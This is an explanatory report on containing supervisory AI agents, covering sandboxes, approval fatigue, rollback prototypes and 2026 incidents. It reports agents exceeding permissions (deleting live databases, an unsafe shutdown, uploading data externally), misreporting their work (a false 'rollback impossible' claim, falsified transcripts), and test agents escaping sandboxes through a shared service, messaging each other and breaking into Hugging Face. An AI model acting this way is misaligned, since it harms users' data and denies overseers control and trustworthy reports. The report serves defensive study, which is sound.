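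- The agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images. It uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was a test image, but a customer's data could have gone the same way.
- While investigating a problem, the agent found a password in a customer's code. It quoted the password in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
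- The agent had to complete five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. In one case it had completed only three when the logging service failed. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives similar examples from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code project. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes such cases to the model taking more initiative than the user intended.

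A network limit would have stopped the screenshot upload, but no sandbox would have stopped the shutdown, because the agent used a permitted command through a permitted route on a machine it was supposed to manage. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do there without asking, and notes that either can fail while the other works.

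Ordinary code could have enforced the five checks. A safety layer might refuse the shutdown command until it has five recent results directly from the checking services, much as Gu and Zhu's harness requires an approval mark before a deployment. When the logging service failed, two results would have been missing and the command would not have run, whatever the agent remembered. This works only for checks that someone has written down in advance, as Microsoft's engineers had.

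### Four layers outside the agent's reach

Microsoft rebuilt the product around four layers of enforcement, all outside the environment in which the agent runs code:

| Layer | What it does | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Runs the agent's code in its own small virtual machine, with outbound traffic blocked by default | The self-arranged login and the uploaded screenshot |
| Credential separation | Attaches credentials at the proxy, so none enters the virtual machine | The self-arranged login |
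| Control of actions | Decides which changes may go ahead without a person | The unsafe shutdown |
| Limits by user | Gives the agent no more authority than the person it is working for | The risk that someone with few permissions could act through a shared agent |

Protecting the saved password requires a further measure, because the password arrived as ordinary data in the results of a legitimate search. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from such results before the model reads them, though it will miss any secrets it doesn't recognize.

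Microsoft currently lets its agent read without asking, requires a person's approval for changes, and blocks deletions. Mehta calls this safe but crude, because it treats restarting a disposable test machine the same as restarting a critical one. Microsoft is building a separate guard to score each proposed action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person.

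Customers can set looser rules. In autonomous mode, the system automatically approves requests even when a customer's rule tells the agent to ask first, according to Microsoft's documentation. Any user can also waive the ask-first rule for a tool within a single conversation. An administrator can install a script that overrides even a rule denying a tool, although the system logs each override. AbdulAziz's figure of 35,000 incidents "handled autonomously" is also hard to reconcile with a rule that every change needs approval, unless the agent mostly investigated or the rule was not yet in force.

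Mehta sums up the design as "the environment is the policy". If the environment permits an action, the agent will eventually take it, whether through an error, an attack or its own ingenuity. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the damage a mistake can do depends on what the agent can access.

This fits the isolation and credential layers well, since code can decide whether a connection or a credential is allowed. It fits the control of actions less well, because the agent sometimes needs to shut a machine down. The planned guard must judge each case and can be wrong. Mehta acknowledges that this is the least settled part of the design.

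Microsoft also continues to find gaps. One let the agent carry out a blocked action by a route that skipped the check, a failure of complete mediation. Another let an outside tool add functions after Microsoft had approved it, and the connection standard had no mechanism for revealing the change. Microsoft has closed both gaps and expects to find others. A plant's allowlist could go out of date in the same way if a supplier's update added functions to a device already on the list.

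### Approval fatigue

Microsoft's rule for changes depends on the person who approves them. Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the requests multiply. The 93 per cent approval rate suggests approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the rate had reached 97 per cent. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, so they seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others.

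Anthropic also reported a controlled test, which is rare in this field. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

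An automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was making this reviewer the default at the time, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on a practice project, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own service could fail, but that does not explain the decline during the session as easily.

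In an independent experiment with everyday tasks, people refused a larger share of unwanted actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who reviewed each action individually, using plain-language descriptions, blocked about 60 per cent of the seven.

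Yan also tested whether people could avoid the prompts by setting rules in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

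Experience with code does not seem to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

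Frequent prompts also lead people to disable or weaken the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI users who switched to a mode with no sandbox or wrote exceptions that allowed almost any program. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. A strict sandbox that constantly interrupts people may therefore protect them less than a looser one they leave on.

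OpenAI's approach resembles Anthropic's. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user for approval, but an automated reviewer examined them instead and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Automated review also has weaknesses. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees. OpenAI's reviewer also never examines actions inside the sandbox. In March, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer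 identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and such changes are a supervisory agent's main job.

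That advice may be more realistic for a plant than the coding figures suggest, because a coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times an hour, while an agent that adjusts setpoints might ask a few times a day. The operator would still need to know what each change will do. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their code were less likely to wave through several kinds of sensitive action. A digital twin's forecast could give a plant operator something equally concrete to check.

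Approval can also extend an agent's authority. When Azure SRE Agent lacks permission for an operation, it can ask a user for approval, and Microsoft's system then carries out the operation with the user's credentials. A hasty approval can therefore let through a bad command that the agent's own permissions would have blocked.

### Lost usefulness and lost visibility

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. In 41 of them, a poorly fitting sandbox was one of the causes. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests or building a program. The software then offered to repeat the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turned the sandbox off.

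The same sandboxes did not protect the files inside them. Harm occurred outside the project folder in 42 per cent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell what had been affected. A sandbox around the folder could have prevented some of that harm, but none of the harm in the other 58 per cent. People mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures do not show how often agents misuse files.

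Sandboxes also need upkeep, because each new task may need another folder, destination or tool. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance for this reason. If nobody has time to update the allowlist carefully, the agent becomes less useful or someone adds an entry that is too broad.

Isolation also makes it harder for security teams to detect intruders. Companies often install security software that monitors every program on a computer. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams found that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A plant owner who isolates a supervisory agent may also find that the site's intrusion alarms no longer cover it.

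OpenAI tries to restore some of this visibility with logs from the agent software itself, which record the user's requests, the approval decisions, the results of commands, and the connections that the proxy allowed or refused. Ordinary security logs show that a file changed, and OpenAI uses these logs to work out why. Few developers seem to keep such records. Only 20 per cent of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. The records need to come from the surrounding software, not the agent's own account, because Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes that they had never made.

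## Evidence on rollback from prototypes and data losses

Operators can also use a full record of an agent's commands to undo them. They need rollback when a bad command gets past the allowlist, the rate limits and any dry run. The published evidence on rollback comes mainly from research prototypes, which their designers tested on simulated tools, and from two accidents in which a coding agent deleted a live database.

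### Snapshots, logs and sagas

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring it requires no knowledge of what the agent did, but also discards everything that other people and programs have done since. If a shop takes a snapshot of its database at midnight and an agent damages the database at noon, restoring the snapshot repairs the damage but loses twelve hours of orders.

A transaction log records each change as it happens, so the shop can restore the midnight snapshot and replay the morning's orders, stopping just before the agent's mistake. If the log also holds the old value of everything that changed, the shop can reverse the agent's changes and leave the rest alone.

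Databases use such logs to group changes into a single transaction. If one change fails, the database reverses the others. Other programs may have to wait until the transaction ends, which is acceptable for a bank transfer that takes milliseconds but not for a task that takes hours. The usual alternative is the saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarchachi and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1987 proposal by the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem.

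A saga splits a long task into short transactions, each with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. However, each step takes effect immediately, so other people can see and act on a half-finished task.

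### Four classes of action

A saga works only if the completed steps can be offset. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It does not change the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
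| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Programmers usually call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Zhai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for actions that only read data.

Suppose an agent supervises a shop's web server, and the disk is nearly full. The agent checks the disk, rents a larger server for $200, sends customers to the new server, and deletes the old server's error logs, which nobody has copied. Customers' payments then start to fail because the payment software does not work on the new server. A saga would work backwards through the four steps:

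| Step, latest first | Class | Action during rollback | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | Irreversible | None available | The logs are gone |
| Send customers to the new server | Reversible | Send them back to the old one | Both servers' settings are as before |
| Rent the new server | Compensable | Cancel the rental | The shop pays a $50 fee |
| Check the disk | Idempotent | None needed | Nothing |

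The order of the offsetting actions matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the saga cancelled the rental first, customers would be using a server that no longer existed. The recovery algorithm that Zhai and colleagues published runs the offsetting actions from the earliest step to the latest, which would cause this problem.

Restoring the settings also does not bring back customers who have bought elsewhere in the meantime. Trying a test payment before deleting the logs would have been a better plan. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the user's wishes, no later planning can fully satisfy the user, and that a conflicting compensable step always involves some loss. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions of the classes. A more capable agent might avoid the bad step, but after the step, only the design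 of the tools determines what the agent can recover. Zhai and colleagues therefore advise designers to add cancellation functions and to put irreversible steps as late as possible.

They also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. In the server example, two of the four tools qualify, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm each can do, so an agent with 99 harmless tools and one that deletes databases has a ratio of 0.99.

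An action's class can also change. A deletion is irreversible only if no backup exists, and a rental company may allow free cancellation on the first day but not on the second. A safety layer that relies on these classes needs current information about backups and deadlines.

### Prototypes that undo failed work

SagaLLM (Edward Chang and Longling Geng, 2025) applies sagas to LLM agents. As Perera and colleagues describe it, an LLM plans the whole task, and a person approves the plan. The LLM then turns the plan into code that pairs each operation with a compensating action. The code keeps these actions on a stack and, if a step fails, runs them starting with the most recent. Another agent checks the results against the task's constraints. Because the LLM also chooses the compensating actions and their details, such as which booking to cancel, it can make mistakes when undoing the task as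 well as when carrying it out.

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), built by Perera and colleagues, does more of the work in ordinary code, which intercepts every tool call and writes it to a persistent log. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses an LLM to look for an alternative. If neither works, RAC offsets every logged call, starting with the latest, and gives the agent a summary of what happened. Developers can specify in advance that "cancel flight" offsets "book flight". Otherwise RAC uses an LLM to guess the pairs, as it did in most of the tests.

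Perera and colleagues compared the two systems with a plain LLM agent and with one whose prompt explained how to recover from failures. Their most relevant tests introduced failures that the task description had not mentioned. The table shows the number of successes in three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model:

| Failure | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
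|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The flight test is the most direct test of rollback because the agent has to cancel two bookings that had succeeded. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, all four systems failed in all three runs. Including the earlier runs, RAC passed this test only twice in six attempts. With so few runs, the differences between systems are uncertain, but the results give little reason to expect that stronger models alone will make rollback reliable.

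On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent succeeds if it either completes the case itself or hands the customer to a person with nothing left half done. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, while the agents without a rollback system succeeded in 45 to 91 per cent, depending on the type of business. On the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99 per cent of the cases itself and SagaLLM 2 per cent.

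A recovery system can also take too many actions. SagaLLM replans when something unexpected happens, and in one test without the usual limits it went through ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Each compensation is a command, and in a plant that many commands could do more damage than the original fault. An undo system therefore needs its own rate limit and a point at which it stops and calls a person.

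Perera and colleagues tested their own system against a rival whose code they had to modify before it would run. Their paper also gives conflicting results for one of the scheduling tasks. One table shows RAC succeeding in all three runs, and another shows it succeeding in one of three. An independent comparison might produce different results.

STRATUS (2026), a system that repairs faults in cloud services, adds a test of whether a repair has helped. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS treats each attempted repair as a transaction with a checkpoint at the start. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS measures the fault's severity with a single score and abandons the attempt if the score gets worse. Suppose the score counts failing components, and a restart raises it from three to five. The undo agent reverses the restart's effects, which should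 bring the score back to three, and STRATUS can then try something else.

This rule suits a supervisory agent because many harmful commands, such as a badly chosen setpoint, succeed without producing an error. A system that monitors the condition of the process could react to these commands without waiting for a failed call. However, the rule depends on the quality of the score. A repair that deletes customer data or slowly fills the memory might look like an improvement when the score is checked.

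### Checking for a way back in advance

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it, much as ADMIT's gates check a plant command before it goes out. Its designers write down how each tool can be undone, and the software compares this list with the current state of the system. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the weight *w* that the designers gave it for their confidence in the entry, while a compensating action scores

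*w* × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects such things as a cancellation fee. An irreversible action scores 0. The score of a whole sequence is that of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses anything below 0.8. For example, a booking with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead. With a loss of 0.3 it scores 0.665, and POLAR refuses it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six models and three types of business. The average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Its score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Customers often request actions that cannot be undone, and an agent that refuses them fails at its job.

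The task score does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment is better evidence of the refusals' drawbacks than of their benefits. Reversibility is also a poor substitute for permission. An agent may have no authority to switch off a cooling pump, even if someone can switch it back on, and the process may overheat in the meantime. A low reversibility score therefore seems a better reason to ask a person than to refuse outright. POLAR has a setting that asks for confirmation, but the comparison covers only the version that refuses.

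### How rarely researchers measure recovery

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions or other state from one task to the next. Only 27 of these works, about 6 per cent, included any rollback mechanism. The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5 per cent in 2026.

Some of these 27 works are about correcting an agent's stored information, some about compensating for a partly finished task, and some about undoing an effect on the outside world. A supervisory agent most needs the last of these, which Ding and colleagues found to be the rarest. No work in their collection reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's state had become corrupted, or what resources it took, though they mention two newer projects that begin to measure recovery. Perera and colleagues tested an easier case, recovery from a tool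 call that fails visibly and immediately.

Corruption is harder to repair because people may not know when it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of LLM agents. The original error typically entered about 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67 per cent of the run. In a run of 100 steps, an error at step 18 might thus show up around step 85, and a snapshot from step 80 would already contain it.

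Wang and colleagues also found that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so a restored agent would have repeated the mistake. A language model made these judgments, and most of the runs involved answering questions, so the proportions may not apply to agents that supervise equipment. Still, they suggest that operators should correct the cause of an error before restarting the agent.

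### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

Lemkin then asked about recovery. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

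Press accounts differ on whether Lemkin could roll back the changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that he could not, which matches the agent's answer but not the outcome. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his own account if he started the rollback himself. NDTV quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the platform had backups and could restore them with one click. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback function that explicitly included database changes.

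The backups had survived, but Lemkin might have given up on them because he believed the agent. Its answer was as unreliable as the reports from Joo and Kim's agents of setpoint changes they never made. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. An operator in the same position needs a written recovery procedure that someone has tested before an emergency.

Replit responded by automatically separating development and live databases and improving its rollback system. It also began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the most important change because it prevents the agent from reaching the live database and deleting it.

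### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells reservation and payment software to car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging system, a separate copy for testing. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database. Some accounts date the deletion to 25 April, but the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives 24 April, and the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post on 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon.

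The database was on Railway, a cloud provider. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token covered the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

Published accounts of the backups seem to contradict each other, mainly because they date from different stages of the incident. Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups were on the same volume as the database and had disappeared with it, and that the most recent copy he could recover was three months old. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* gave the same account and described staff rebuilding records by hand.

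Railway then recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. He explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site regardless of a customer's settings. He does not say which copy Railway used. The early reports therefore overstated the final loss, though they matched what PocketOS could see at the time.

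*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days after the deletion. The 30 hours may be a misreading, since Crane's statement used that figure for the timeline of events. Either way, rental companies lost access to their bookings for more than a day, and recovering the data did not undo the disruption.

PocketOS could not have counted on this recovery. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April and asked for help in the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but not one made by a program that sent the request directly, as the agent had done.

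Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests and now delays the deletion of backups as well. In Zhai and colleagues' terms, changing the tool made an irreversible action reversible. The outcome also depends less on how careful the agent is. The change helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days and the agent's credentials cannot shorten the delay.

Both companies recovered their data because a copy survived the agent's actions. Two well-publicised cases are not enough to estimate how often that happens, but they show why the owner of a supervisory agent should keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete or overwrite. Without one, a single bad command can destroy both the system and its backups.

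### Effects that rollback does not reach

Restoring a backup reverses changes only in the system that was backed up. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent had to ask a colleague a question through a company's chat system. It changed the name on its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name. Similarly, restoring a local database doesn't undo messages, payments or orders to suppliers. Restoring an agent can also lead it to repeat an action it has already taken.

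Compensating actions can fail too. An airline may refuse a cancellation, or a valve may stick when the agent tries to reopen it. In the algorithm that Perera and colleagues published, RAC stops at the first compensation that fails, leaves the earlier steps in place and reports the error to the user. Stopping is sometimes the safest choice. In the server example, the rental should continue if the attempt to send customers back to the old server fails. In other cases, stopping leaves bookings that the system could have cancelled. RAC also assumes that an action has no side effects if it cannot find a way to compensate for that action. This is reasonable for displaying a message but dangerous for deleting a file, so a cautious owner would want a person to review every tool without a known compensation.

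Rollback becomes harder when several agents or people change the same system. Suppose an agent increases a website's servers from 10 to 14. Traffic then grows, and a second agent increases them to 20. If the first agent's change turns out to be a mistake, restoring the old value of 10 would also remove the six servers the second agent added, and the website might fail. Removing only the first agent's four would leave 16, which might still be too few if the second agent had counted on having 20.

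A safety layer can detect the conflict by checking whether the current value is still 14 before it restores the old one, and it can call a person if it is not. This check misses cases where another agent has used the value without changing it, for instance to decide how much work to send. Finding such dependencies requires a log that covers all the agents, but Ding and colleagues found that almost all the transaction methods in their survey were for single agents.

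In a plant, it may no longer be possible to return to an earlier state. If an agent turns off the heating on a pipe that carries molten plastic, the plastic may set, and turning the heating back on may not restore the flow. Restoring the original setpoint, as Joo and Kim's script did after every run, would not help in that case. None of the four prototypes addresses this problem, because they all act on software or simulated services.

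For a physical process, it is more useful to aim for a safe state that the plant can still reach. Perera and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Unruh and colleagues, which similarly argued that software agents should aim for an acceptable state when exact recovery is impossible. For the blocked pipe, that might mean stopping the pump and draining the sections where the contents are still liquid. Engineers have to work out such a procedure in advance, and a dry run can check whether it still suits the plant's condition.

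## Investigations of test sandboxes that failed to contain agents

An allowlist or rate limit restrains an agent only while the agent stays inside its sandbox. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each investigated security tests in which agents had acted on real systems that nobody meant them to touch. Long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning let the investigators describe the failed boundaries in unusual detail.

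These incidents cannot show how often a supervisory agent would leave its sandbox. The testers had told the models to break into computers. To measure the most the models could do, they had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. An agent that keeps an office at 21 °C has much less reason to attack anything. But some of the weak points, such as a service shared by many sandboxes and a network setting nobody had checked, were of kinds that are common in plants and data centres.

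### A shared service at OpenAI

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never planned to release. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but according to OpenAI's (2026) disclosure of the incident, the agents could reach one internal service, which fetched software packages from outside for them to install.

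Agents found flaws in this service and reached the internet through it. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, because they expected it to hold material about the test. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

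Agents also used the service as a channel to each other. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many sandboxes shared the service, so an agent could leave text there for others to find. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated this with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the channel between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

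Lampson's confinement rule allows calls to a trusted program, and OpenAI trusted the package service. But the service had undiscovered flaws and its own outside connection. Allowlisting a service can therefore grant an agent more than the functions the service openly offers, because an agent that takes over the service can reach everything the service can.

Many plants have comparable services that a supervisory agent may need, such as a database of sensor readings or a server that distributes software updates. The owner can give the agent a separate copy of the service, with separate credentials, and use network rules to limit where that copy may connect.

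Cooperation between agents also weakens rate limits. If each of 700 agents is allowed to send ten requests an hour, together they can send 7,000. A cap that protects a shared chiller or server therefore has to count all agents' changes combined.

### Tasks without a solution

ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the channel. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the channel the longer they were allowed to work.

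A supervisory agent can be in a similar position when its limits prevent it from reaching its target. When one of Joo and Kim's agents had used up its cumulative allowance, it only sent more requests to the safety layer, which refused them. A more capable agent with more tools might look for another way to reach the target. Designers can reduce this risk by checking beforehand that the agent can reach the target within its limits, and by giving it a permitted way to stop and report that it can't.

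### Missed signs and late detection

Agents first left a message for one another in the package service on 12 May, during a training run. The table gives OpenAI's account of what followed.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | A team saw the messages and the internet access, but the activity went on |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
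| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service after taking administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew of |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff followed up an alert and began stopping the test the same day |

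Staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the service. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents were exchanging messages or what this could lead to, and they let security tests resume on 7 July.

The rebuild resembles a rollback, and it failed because the cause of the problem lay outside the restored state, as Wang and colleagues found in many of their failed runs. The research model had trained during the weeks when the first message channel and internet route were open. OpenAI later found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended tools and channels. Restoring a clean copy of the service did not change the model, and agents found another way out within two days.

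Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after staff investigating the latest alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI's first public statement credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. The team did discover the activity inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems.

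### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the package service from this environment. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It is also trying to prevent agents and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

OpenAI also changed how staff respond to alerts. An automated monitor checks the models' written reasoning and actions, and pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June staff had confirmed that the alert was genuine and let the test continue, so a similar rule could have stopped that run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An industrial plant can usually tolerate such a pause, because its ordinary control loops hold the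 last setpoints while the supervisory agent is paused.

OpenAI believes the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company produced these results itself, after it knew what to look for, and some are preliminary. They still suggest that an ordinary deployed agent poses much less risk than the July incident implies.

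### What the independent investigators found

METR and Redwood's findings differ from OpenAI's account that the agents were trying to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours, but expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Because the agents expected one, they researched ways to falsify their records, when OpenAI would have wanted them to give up.

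Some of that research succeeded. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the record at some point did not match what the agent had done, though the falsifications were small. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two findings may concern different records. Either way, the falsified transcripts are a further reason to keep a safety layer's log out of the agent's reach.

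The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. METR also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators affected some of its judgments about wording.

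The investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's response, so the timeline of missed signs rests mainly on OpenAI's account. OpenAI has little reason to invent such mistakes, but it may have left some out.

### A simulation label on a live connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a seventh run, which made a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed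 signs of internet access. It found no other case of similar severity.

The same partner company had built all the tests involved. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access and their surroundings were simulated. But a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the internet connection open, so the models could get online without breaking out of the sandbox.

They responded in different ways:

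- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it before the registry removed it about an hour later.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
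- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The first three incidents happened from April onwards and came to light in late July. The fourth happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

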